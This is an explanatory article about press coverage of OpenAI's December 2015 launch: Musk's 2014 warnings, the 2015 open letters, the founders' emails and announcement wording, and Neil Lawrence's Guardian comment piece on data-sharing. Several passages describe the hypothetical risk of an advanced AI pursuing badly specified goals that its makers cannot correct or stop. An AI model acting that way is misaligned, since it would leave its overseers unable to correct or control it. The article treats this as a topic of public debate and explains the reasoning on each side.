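# The Guardian's coverage of OpenAI's founding in December 2015 and its safety rationale

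## Warnings about AI in the news before OpenAI, 2014 to 2015

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, announced it on 11 December 2015 with $1bn in pledges. They argued that a bad outcome from artificial intelligence (AI) would be less likely if a non-profit spread the technology widely. The Guardian reported the launch and ran a comment article on it within three days.

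By December 2015, newspaper readers had read about the idea that AI might be disastrous for humanity. Over the previous fourteen months, Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and thousands of AI researchers had made or signed warnings. They differed a good deal in what they asked for and how sure they were, but reporters often treated their warnings as alike.

### The terms, and what AI could do in 2015

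An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A war or pandemic that killed millions would not count if humanity later recovered. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom helped develop the idea. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a magazine briefing available from the Oxford Martin School, Bostrom counts advanced AI among these risks, alongside giant asteroid strikes and all-out nuclear war.

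Human-level AI, as OpenAI's founders used the phrase in 2015, is AI that matches people at virtually every intellectual task. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the best-known account of the danger. The worry was that a machine as capable as the people who build AI could help to build a better one, so progress might continue past the human level without pause. If the resulting system pursued goals that its makers had specified badly, they might be unable to correct or stop it. The book was discussed in academic journals as well as in the press. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed it for the journal *Futures* as a study of the risks that future AI may pose to human civilisation.

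No system of 2015 came near either threshold. Most of the recent progress had come from deep learning, in which programmers train a network of many layers of simple calculating units by adjusting the strengths of its connections until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech and labelling photographs. Google's DeepMind laboratory had also used it to train a program that played dozens of Atari video games from the pixels, though the program had to learn each game afresh. Programs were generally this specialised. A network trained to label photographs could do nothing else, and no program could hold an open-ended conversation or write a competent essay on request. Researchers disagreed widely about how long human-level AI would take. At a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, most of the AI researchers present guessed that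 it would arrive before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?*, while some experts elsewhere put it centuries away.

### Musk at MIT, October 2014

Musk gave his most quoted warning about AI on 24 October 2014, at the centenary celebration of the aeronautics and astronautics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The department's head, Jaime Peraire, interviewed him on stage. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* describes a conversation about reusable rockets and Mars, where Musk wanted a colony as "insurance" against human extinction on Earth, but omits his remarks on AI.

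Musk made these remarks in reply to a question from the audience, which The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* transcribed in full. The questioner called AI possibly the biggest "gamechanger" ever and asked whether Musk had any plans to enter the field, what he thought of AI in general, and whether it was close to ready. Musk first urged great care and said, "If I had to guess at what our biggest existential threat is ..." He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", which he suggested might be at the national and international level, so that people did not do "something very foolish". He closed with the line that made the headlines, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and added that in stories the man with the pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon,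 but it "doesn't work out".

When someone then asked whether this ruled out sending HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to Mars, Musk replied that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison. He seems to have kept thinking about the subject, since Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* reports that he had to ask the next person to repeat a question about telecommunications.

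Musk did not say whether he planned to enter the field. He hedged his statement about the threat twice in one sentence, with "if I had to guess" and "probably", and his call for regulation was nearly as tentative. Only the demon comparison came without a hedge. It warned that people who build powerful AI will be overconfident about their ability to control it, but Musk did not explain how or when this would happen. He also gave no probability of disaster, and he could have ranked AI first among existential threats while thinking all of them unlikely.

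Much of the coverage made it hard to tell that Musk was guessing. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), by a reporter who was at the event, opens with the unqualified statement that Musk calls AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and quotes the guess a paragraph later. In *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, a report for *Time*, Kedmey (2014) wrote that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms", which is close to the opposite of what happened, although Kedmey did write that AI "could" pose the threat. The Independent's report, available as the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, changed the phrase to the "biggest existential threat there is" just above a quotation containing the word "probably". Reporters' transcriptions differ slightly ("If I were to guess" in some, "If I had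 to guess" in others), but the full quotations all keep the conditional. Journalists dropped it in their summaries. When the BBC interviewed Hawking later that year, its report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, mentioned in passing that Musk had warned that AI "is" our biggest existential threat. The slip was avoidable, since the magazine briefing on Bostrom and Musk kept the "probably".

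The Guardian had covered Musk's interest in AI since at least the summer of 2014. Alex Hern wrote about it on 18 June, and Samuel Gibbs reported the MIT remarks on 27 October. Manchester University, in the United States, later combined the two articles into a short reading for students, *A.I. “is our biggest existential threat”*. The text quotes Musk's guess word for word, but the heading omits that he was guessing. The reading also covers Musk's investments in DeepMind, which he backed early and Google then bought, and in Vicarious, a San Francisco company that wanted to build a computer that thinks like a person. Musk, who invested in Vicarious in March 2014, told CNBC that the aim was to keep an eye on the field rather than to earn a return, because "there is potentially a dangerous outcome there".

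Musk had expressed concern about AI before his answer at MIT. In August he had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". When the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge posted his MIT remarks, it noted that he had joined its advisory board some months before the symposium.

### Doubts about the threat

A working AI researcher answered Musk within about a week in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The researcher objected that the word "biggest" is ambiguous. If it means most certain to destroy humanity, a large asteroid is a better candidate. If it means most likely to do serious harm soon, most scientists would probably name climate change or an Ebola pandemic. The researcher thought AI was more likely to take people's jobs and so widen the gap between rich and poor.

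The distinction is fair, but the size of an existential threat is the overall chance that it causes extinction, which neither reading quite measures. An asteroid strike may be nearly certain to kill everyone if it happens and still add little to the total risk, because large strikes are so rare. Climate change may be much more likely than AI to cause serious harm without being more likely to cause extinction. To contradict Musk's guess, the researcher would have had to compare the chances of extinction from each threat, and nobody had good numbers for AI. The point about jobs is still a reason to attend to nearer harms, whatever one thinks of the distant ones.

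Rollo Carpenter, a developer of conversational software whose views the BBC reported alongside Hawking's, expected full AI within a few decades. He was optimistic about the result, but thought people could not know whether a machine cleverer than themselves would help them without limit, sideline them or conceivably destroy them.

John Naughton, a columnist on the Observer, then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, focused on the software people already used. *When I Say "Bruno Latour" I Don't Mean "Banana Till"* (Naughton, 2015) was his response when the website Edge asked a large group of writers and scientists what they thought about machines that think. Naughton wrote as a disciple of Doug Engelbart, the computing pioneer who saw computers as tools for extending the human mind. Search engines had become a workable aid to memory, Naughton wrote, but they were "still pretty dumb". The essay's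 title comes from dictation software that had just misheard the French philosopher's name. Naughton wanted to be able to ask a computer whether Robert Nozick's account of how states arise is really an extreme case of network effects, and to get an answer about as good as an average graduate student's, but he wrote that this was "still a long way off".

It turned out to be less than a decade off. But Naughton was sceptical only about the machines of the time. His essay ends by quoting and agreeing with Bostrom's image of a train that may not even slow down at "Humanville Station". Someone could find the software of 2015 "pathetic", as Naughton did, and still accept the argument about where the research might lead, because that argument is mainly about what happens after machines reach the human level, rather than how near they are.

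### The January 2015 letter and Musk's $10m

Researchers took up the subject at a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, held by the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation that worked on existential risks. Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, described the aim as finding research that would help maximise AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls. Musk took part, and both he and Hawking were members of the institute's scientific advisory board.

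CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed an open letter. The text is still on the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories note that AI has had "remarkable successes" in tasks such as speech recognition, image classification and machine translation, and they expect heavy investment as small improvements become worth large sums. They therefore recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which they explain as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document lists research topics, from computer security to law and economics. In the letter itself, the signatories do not mention extinction or superintelligence, or ask for regulation or a slowdown.

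That mildness helps explain who signed. The signatories include all three founders of DeepMind, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who would help found OpenAI. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for years, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a prominent critic of such warnings. When *AI Magazine* printed the text, also under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its editor put the number of signatures at nearly 7,000.

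The Register (2015), a British technology news site, led with Hawking, Musk and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, and reported that the letter called for "greater caution in the use of artificial intelligence". The researchers wanted people to study a problem, but a reader of the news could easily conclude that they wanted people to hold back from using AI.

Musk's gift came on 15 January. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduced the institute's announcement, in which Musk cited the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He agreed with them and was "today committing $10M". The institute would run the programme and accept applications worldwide. Most of the money was for technical AI research, and the rest was for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

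Musk's $10m was strictly a pledge, though headlines called it a donation. Galef (2015) described it as a pledge a week later in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups had received shares of $7m in grants by July. The pledge had therefore led to research grants within about six months, but the $7m total does not show how much Musk had paid by then, because the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project was also a partner in the programme.

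### The July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons

On 28 July 2015, at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers used the institute's next open letter to call for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. This includes an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because a human chooses their targets.

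The signatories believed that such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". They granted that replacing soldiers with machines saves lives on the owner's side, but thought it would also make going to war easier. Their main argument was that the weapons would spread. If one major military power developed them, others would follow, and because the weapons need no rare or costly materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The researchers also feared that a public backlash against AI weapons would deprive society of AI's benefits.

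The signatories cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers as precedents. These are only partly reassuring, because if autonomous weapons are as cheap and easy to make as the signatories argued, a ban on them is harder to police than one on nuclear arms, and the letter does not propose inspections. The Conversation reported that the signatories were urging the United Nations to support a ban, but the letter does not name a body that should impose one.

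More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter when it came out. A day later Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) that over 1,700 researchers and 11,000 others had signed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that wanted a ban, later counted 2,981 researchers and 17,190 other endorsers. The signers included Musk, Hawking, Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, and Russell and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had both also signed in January.

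The letter warns of people using fairly simple machines to kill other people, a danger that doesn't require superintelligence or even human-level AI. Musk's "demon" warning was about a machine that its makers could not control. Journalists tended to conflate the two dangers, partly because the same celebrities had spoken about both. The Conversation's report on the weapons letter also mentioned that Musk, Hawking and Wozniak had all recently warned of AI's dangers to mankind, and included Wozniak's view that people would be fine as the robots' pets.

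The weapons letter received heavy press coverage despite its dry text. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles that the letter had generated by 25 August and notes that much of the attention went to the prominent signatories. It names Musk first, and in December reporters returned to his warnings to explain why OpenAI existed.

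## How the founders wrote the announcement, May to December 2015

On 25 May 2015, seven months after his remarks at MIT, Musk received an email from Sam Altman, the president of Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley firm that invests in very young companies. Altman had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He proposed that a non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, the staff would receive pay like that at a start-up if the project worked, and the group would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

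These messages are public because Musk later sued OpenAI. Some were court exhibits, and OpenAI published others to defend itself. The two opposing sides chose which messages to release, so a subject's absence from them is weak evidence that the founders didn't discuss it.

By 24 June Altman had a five-point plan, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces from the court record. The mission was to create "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman thought the safest version of the future. Safety should be "a first-class requirement", but he did not explain what that would involve. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building. Altman hoped to reduce the conflict of interest by paying them partly in YC shares, whose value did not depend on what they built.

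A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Although the plan aimed to empower individuals, only five people would decide what that phrase meant when it was unclear. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He also left open how much the laboratory would publish, expecting "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, or release as code that anyone can use.

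The last point was about a letter on regulation, which Altman wanted to hold back until the laboratory was running. He was happy to leave Musk's name off it. Musk, who had argued at MIT for regulatory oversight, answered "Agree on all". The founders did not mention regulation when they announced OpenAI in December.

### The board's consent and the $1bn

The two men were discussing money by October. Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that Altman suggested Musk commit $100m. Musk worried about who would be in charge. He called governance "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction, according to an exchange quoted in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*.

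On 20 November Altman described a plan to register the laboratory, which he still called YC AI, as a non-profit in Delaware. Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, the Google researcher they were recruiting, would sit on its board and later elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule.

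This was the most concrete safety measure in the founders' published emails from 2015, and it was fairly narrow. It covered the release of a dangerous system but gave the board no special power over whether researchers built one. It also relied on the judgement of directors who, at first, would all be founders.

Musk's reply did not address the rule. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC, complained that YC stock plus a non-profit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", and thought an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better. In a December post, OpenAI (2024) cited the email as evidence that Musk had questioned the non-profit from the start. He had questioned it briefly, but less than three weeks later he was drafting an announcement that described OpenAI as a non-profit.

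Greg Brockman, formerly Stripe's chief technology officer, sent Musk a link to an early draft of the announcement on 22 November. The draft is still online as YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, but it is undated, so it may include later edits. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the founders thought should be "owned by the world", like the International Space Station. They listed existential risk and job losses among the problems ahead, and put the funders' commitments at "more than $100M".

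Brockman thought the text should appeal mainly to the researchers they hoped to hire. Musk preferred to aim it more at the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us", and to link to a longer version for recruits. He also thought they needed a much bigger funding figure than $100m "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and should say they were starting with a $1bn commitment. He wrote "This is real" and said he would cover whatever the others did not provide.

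So the figure began as a judgement about how the laboratory would look next to its rivals. OpenAI (2024) confirmed in a March post that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100m. The donor lists also suggest this origin, because the total rose about tenfold without any new backers. The early draft and the published announcement name the same nine, except that the announcement replaces Amazon with Amazon Web Services and Y Combinator with YC Research, its non-profit arm. Some donors may have raised their pledges in between, but the only known promise large enough to account for the increase is Musk's private one, which the announcement omits.

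The $1bn figure had some basis. Musk was rich enough to make the offer credible, and the founders said they expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years. But the announcement did not make clear how heavily the $1bn depended on Musk, and the non-profit eventually raised far less.

### The opening paragraphs

On 8 December, three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the opening summary mattered most because it was what everyone would read and "what the press mostly quotes". He added that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent and that he was not sure Brockman "totally gets that". This was a little unfair, since Brockman had argued for addressing researchers in November, while Musk had argued for addressing the public.

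Musk attached three paragraphs of his own, and Altman sent back a revision about an hour later. Much of their wording survived, including the aim of benefiting "humanity as a whole", but the founders changed three points before publication.

| | Musk's draft | Altman's draft | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | The power of AI should be "not overly concentrated" | AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" | No direct mention |
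| Wide distribution | The company's philosophy is to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | The company can focus on "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" | AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
| Pay | "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" | Same as Musk's | "the work is difficult" |

In the published sentence, only the word "evenly" still expressed the fear of concentrated power that had driven the project since Altman's remark about Google. The change in the wording about distribution matters more for what OpenAI had promised. In both drafts the company itself spreads the technology, but in the published sentence the founders state a belief about how AI should be distributed and attach a condition to it.

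Nobody explains in the released emails why the line about pay disappeared, but it would soon have been awkward. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The first offers had been for $175,000. Brockman wrote two months later that they had added $100,000 to each salary the day after the launch. Even then the pay was low for the field. Wojciech Zaremba, a founding member, had a verbal offer of about $1.25m a year from Facebook. Sutskever, whom the announcement names as research director, did not firmly commit to Altman until launch day.

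Musk was right that the press would quote the opening summary. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both did so within a day.

### The published text

Brockman, Sutskever and "the OpenAI team" signed the announcement, "Introducing OpenAI". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it in full the same day for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the year's two open letters. Brockman was chief technology officer, and the other founding members were Zaremba, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman and Pamela Vagata. Altman and Musk, whom the early draft lists as advisers, had become co-chairs. The group had five other advisers, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the January letter on AI research, and the computing pioneer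 Alan Kay. The individual donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, the investor Peter Thiel and Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of YC. The corporate backers included Amazon Web Services, YC Research and the Indian software company Infosys.

The founders wrote that they would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world, but they did not promise to publish everything or to release trained models. The early draft had said that the group's work would "be shared freely with the world", but at the researchers' discretion and "with an exception for safety". The published version omitted both the general commitment to share and the explicit exception.

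The founders were also much more restrained about danger than Musk had been at MIT. They dropped the phrase "existential risk" and wrote one sentence about how hard it is to imagine the damage that human-level AI could do to society "if built or used incorrectly". Most of the background section is a cheerful account of deep learning, in which they write that people have begun to see what it might be like for computers to create and to dream. On the OpenAI (2015) web page, "dream" links to a Guardian article from June of that year.

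### The safety rationale

Even so, the founders argued in the announcement that OpenAI would make a bad outcome less likely. They spread the argument over several paragraphs and left parts of it unstated, but it goes roughly as follows.

1. Human-level AI may arrive at a time that nobody can predict. The founders argued for this from the field's history. Researchers once expected that a program able to play chess would lead them to general intelligence, but the solution was mostly a search through a huge number of moves. Deep learning then began to succeed after decades of exploration. These surprises are good evidence that forecasts are unreliable. They are weaker evidence that human-level AI will arrive at all, which the founders inferred from the expectation that researchers would "keep whittling away" at the limits of current systems.

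2. Human-level AI could do great good or great harm. The founders assumed this. Their phrase "built or used incorrectly" covers both a machine that its makers cannot control and a machine that people use to hurt others, but they did not describe how either would come about.

3. A profit motive, or a single owner, makes harm likelier. The founders asserted that researchers without financial obligations can "better focus on a positive human impact". They gave no argument about a single owner, and only their wish for AI to be "evenly" distributed hints at the worry.

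4. A leading research institution should therefore exist that can put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and it should spread the benefits of AI widely. This is the conclusion. It depends on two further assumptions, that a non-profit could keep up with Google and that it would go on behaving like a non-profit once it had something valuable.

The argument also depends on a premise in Altman's first email, that nobody can stop AI. If governments could halt or slow the research, founding another ambitious laboratory would be a strange response to the danger, because it would add a competitor to the race. The announcement didn't include that premise or Altman's reason for believing it, if he had one beyond intuition.

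The claim that wide distribution makes people safer also needs more support than the announcement gives it. Musk and Altman argued for it in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the online magazine Backchannel published on launch day. They said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no individual or small group had far more power than everyone else. When Levy asked whether this would also help a villain, Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, much as society does now. The early draft contains a milder form of the idea, a future of "many independent agents working with many different humans". Brockman stated the condition for this most clearly in March 2016, when he wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. He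 added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

This is a reasonable argument about tyranny. A company or government that alone controlled human-level AI would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and sharing the technology would reduce it. The argument is weaker when applied to misuse, because it depends on defence being about as easy as attack. If one person with a capable AI can release a deadly pathogen, a million well-meaning people with the same AI may be too late to help. It also barely addresses the danger Musk had described at MIT, where the people who build a machine cannot control it, since sharing that machine would only give more people one they cannot control.

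Karpathy, then finishing a doctorate at Stanford, explained the reasoning about profit in an interview with Fan (2015), *Inside OpenAI*, a few days after the launch. He did not see AI as a threat over the next five or ten years, beyond what one might expect from more automation. But he argued that if there was a 1% chance of "something crazy and groundbreaking", it mattered who achieved it first, because a big company with a monopoly on the research would have incentives that were "not necessarily aligned with what is good for humanity". When Fan asked whether OpenAI was comfortable as a gatekeeper, he called it a "lesser evil" argument and added, "I think it's still bad".

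The reply is unusually frank about a tension in the plan. The founders wanted AI to be evenly distributed, but they also wanted their laboratory to lead. Those aims are compatible only if the leader gives away much of what it has. Karpathy thought OpenAI would share its work by default but was "not obligated to share everything", and in that sense he considered its name a misnomer.

Karpathy also said that the team was "not currently actively working on AI safety" and that much of the research it planned looked conventional. This fits the founders' published argument. They expected to make AI safer by influencing who developed it and who received it, whereas the research programme Musk had funded in January aimed to make the systems themselves reliable. The team was only days old and could hardly have had results on safety, but he was describing its plans as well as its current work.

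### A missing word

The announcement's only explicit reference to safety was a condition in its second paragraph, that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". Conn, AFP and MIT Technology Review all give this wording. The version on OpenAI's website, as stored in June 2026, reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). The page is still dated 11 December 2015 and does not mention a revision.

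Somebody has edited the page, since it also has a different Twitter handle from the one in Conn's copy and lacks the contact email address. It is harder to establish when the word "safely" was removed. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), a write-up dated 11 December, already has the shorter wording, which may mean that two versions existed on the first day. But the write-up combines phrases from different paragraphs into a single quotation, so its writer may have trimmed the sentence. No one has given a public reason for the change, and a copy-editor may just have been tidying a clumsy phrase.

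The edit still changes the meaning. Under the 2015 sentence, AI should spread only as widely as is safe, so a laboratory that withheld a dangerous system would be following its founding principles. The later wording removes that condition and leaves only what is possible as the limit. Anyone who judges OpenAI's record on openness from its current page will therefore think the founders' ideal was less conditional than the one reporters read in December 2015.

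## What the Guardian and other outlets reported in December 2015

The Guardian published a news report on OpenAI on 12 December 2015, the day after the launch. It described OpenAI as a non-profit backed by $1bn in pledges from Musk, Altman and others, with the stated aim of developing AI that benefits humanity. It also mentioned Musk's earlier warnings about AI. This description is general and was written without consulting the report's text.

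Two days later the Guardian ran a comment article, *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*, by Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning. Machine learning covers any method by which a computer learns from data, including deep learning. Lawrence had chaired that year's Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), the field's main academic meeting, which had just taken place in Montreal. OpenAI had timed its announcement to coincide with the conference. Lawrence wrote that Google, Facebook and OpenAI all threw parties with open bars there to attract the best young researchers.

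### "Sentient algorithms"

Lawrence dealt with the safety rationale in one sentence, writing that OpenAI wanted to avoid AI's existential risks by "sharing its sentient algorithms with all".

The word "sentient" is wrong. A sentient being can feel or experience things, and the founders had not claimed that their software would. OpenAI was three days old and had not released any algorithms. The phrase is especially odd in an article that mostly corrects popular misconceptions of AI. An editor may have added it, but Lawrence kept it when he reposted the article on his own site.

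The rest of the sentence is closer to the truth, though the founders had not promised to share everything with everyone, and their announcement had not mentioned existential risk, which Lawrence gave as their motive. He did not explain why sharing algorithms might reduce that risk. Musk and Altman argued that people with similar AI systems could keep each other in check, and without that explanation a reader could easily find the plan baffling.

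### The recipe, the ingredients and the oven

Lawrence focused on whether sharing algorithms would spread the power of AI at all. He began with the common belief that researchers program an intelligence directly by telling it how to react. The first generation of AI worked roughly that way. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies a method of learning, the computer applies it to data, and the machine's decisions come from both the method and the data.

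He compared this to baking. The learning algorithm is the recipe, and the data are the eggs and flour. The baking facilities are vast computing centres, which Google and Facebook often put near hydroelectric power stations because electricity is cheaper there. If a company publishes its code for recognising faces, a student can download it the same afternoon, but the network's answers will be no better than guesses until it is trained. To train it, the student would need a huge collection of labelled photographs and the computers to process them, both of which the company has kept.

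As his best evidence, Lawrence wrote that the ideas behind the current advances had all come from universities, and that progress had been slow because researchers lacked data and large computers. If the ideas were published years before anyone could do much with them, then a shortage of ideas was not what held the field back. The founders' account of deep learning's slow start supports this.

Lawrence thought Google and Facebook had already published so much code "probably" because their real value was in the data they held "about each one of us", so they lost little by giving away their methods. The companies were also competing for researchers, who generally like to publish, and that alone might have persuaded them to share.

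OpenAI had so far concentrated on hiring deep-learning specialists, and Lawrence thought its first appointments were of the highest quality. But he pointed out that most commercial machine learning is simpler than deep learning and needs "pizza-chef" more than "pastry-chef" skills. The systems that choose advertisements make money because companies feed them enormous amounts of data. OpenAI had excellent specialists but no obvious source of data. Opening the benefits of AI to all would therefore require a source of good data that everyone could use, which Lawrence expected to be harder to set up than a way of sharing code.

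The headline makes a stronger claim than the article. Lawrence called access to data an open question and acknowledged that OpenAI might announce partnerships with companies that had data. He also had a cause to promote, since he had founded the Open Data Science Initiative in 2014 to work on the availability of data, but that is no reason to think he was wrong.

### What follows for the safety rationale

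As Lawrence argued, publishing code isn't enough to distribute AI evenly. That is a serious problem for the founders, whose defence against misuse required many people to have similarly capable AI. If OpenAI published all its methods but only a few companies had the data and computers to exploit them, those companies would gain the most. Openness about code could even increase the concentration of power that Altman and Musk set out to prevent.

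The argument is weaker on data than on computing. DeepMind's Atari program, for instance, learned from games it played itself, so its makers did not need a large store of personal information. A laboratory working on games or simulated robots could do a good deal without Facebook's photographs, though it would still have to pay for computing power.

The baking analogy also leaves out the trained model, which corresponds to the finished cake. Anyone with a trained network's file can copy and use it without the original data or repeating the training. Releasing trained models would therefore spread much more power than releasing code, even if the recipients still depended on the laboratory for the next model. The founders had not promised to release them, and Lawrence did not ask them to.

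Lawrence also did not ask whether spreading the power would make people safer. A farmers' market for data would be open to people with bad intentions too, so it would help against monopoly but might make misuse worse. He came close to the problem of control when he observed that bakers do not control how a cake emerges from the oven, and that researchers likewise "don't control every decision that the computer will make". Musk's worry at MIT was about a much more extreme case of this. Lawrence used the observation only to explain why the quality of data matters.

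### Seven other reports

Most other journalists wrote about the launch within a day or two. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* appeared moments after the announcement. Higginbotham (2015) covered it for Fortune that evening in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*. Quartz, a business news site, interviewed Altman for a report available as the World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015). The Hartford Business Journal's *Elon Musk and tech heavies invest $1 billion in artificial intelligence*, apparently a CNN report, includes another interview with Altman. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015) followed on 13 December. The table compares these five with the reports by AFP and MIT Technology Review.

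| Report | Quotes the opening summary? | Mentions Musk's fears? | How it describes the $1bn | Says some research may stay private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular Science | Yes | Yes | Backers "claim to have garnered" it and will spend a small fraction in the next few years | No |
| Higginbotham (Fortune) | Yes | No | "Donated", with a tiny fraction to be spent in the next few years | No, says any advances will be public |
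| World Economic Forum (Quartz) | One phrase | Yes | "Pledged", nothing on the pace of spending | No |
| AFP | Yes | Yes | "Pledged", with a tiny fraction to be spent in the next few years | No |
| MIT Technology Review | Yes | No | A "billion-dollar nonprofit" | No |
| Hartford Business Journal (CNN) | No | Yes | Backers are "committing" it, nothing on the pace of spending | Yes |
| SiliconANGLE | Yes | Yes | "Spend" in the headline, "donations" in the text | No |

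Musk was broadly right in predicting that the press would mostly quote the opening summary. Five of the seven reports quote its statements about OpenAI's goal or beliefs. The only part of the summary that Quartz quoted was the description of OpenAI as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company". Higginbotham, however, quoted far more from the later paragraphs about OpenAI's plans than from the summary. No one quoted the background section on chess and deep learning. Quartz and CNN quoted the founders' one sentence about the damage that human-level AI could do, and AFP quoted it before the summary.

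Seven reports that happen to still be online are a small, unsystematic sample, and some reached many more readers than others. For instance, other papers reprinted AFP's text, including the South China Morning Post, which ran it under the headline *Tech titans including Tesla's Musk and cofounders of LinkedIn, PayPal*.

The quotations also help date the change in OpenAI's sentence about distributing AI. AFP and MIT Technology Review still included "safely" in their quotations on 12 December, but a day later SiliconANGLE quoted the whole sentence with the shorter ending now on OpenAI's page. The Kurzweil Library's write-up has the same ending, and two writers are less likely than one to have trimmed the quotation in the same way. OpenAI therefore probably removed "safely" within about two days of the launch, long before anybody could have accused it of breaking a promise about openness.

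### Pledges, fears and secrecy

To understand the $1bn figure, readers had to distinguish money promised from money received, and the total from the budget for the near future. AFP made both distinctions. Higginbotham reported the slow spending but called the money "donated", which suggests that OpenAI already had it. The Japan Times (2015) wrote that executives "are pouring $1 billion into a nonprofit".

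*Artificial-Intelligence Research Center Is Founded* (2015), a report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted on launch day, uses the most cautious wording, saying that the investors "planned to commit" $1bn in the long term. Musk told its reporter, "Everyone who is listed as a contributor has made a substantial commitment". None of the seven reports in the table lists the amount from each donor, so their readers could not have known how much of the total might depend on Musk's private promise to cover any shortfall.

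Altman did not help keep the distinction clear. When Quartz compared the sum with Toyota's recent $1bn pledge for AI and robotics, he answered that OpenAI would "hopefully" spend it better than Toyota.

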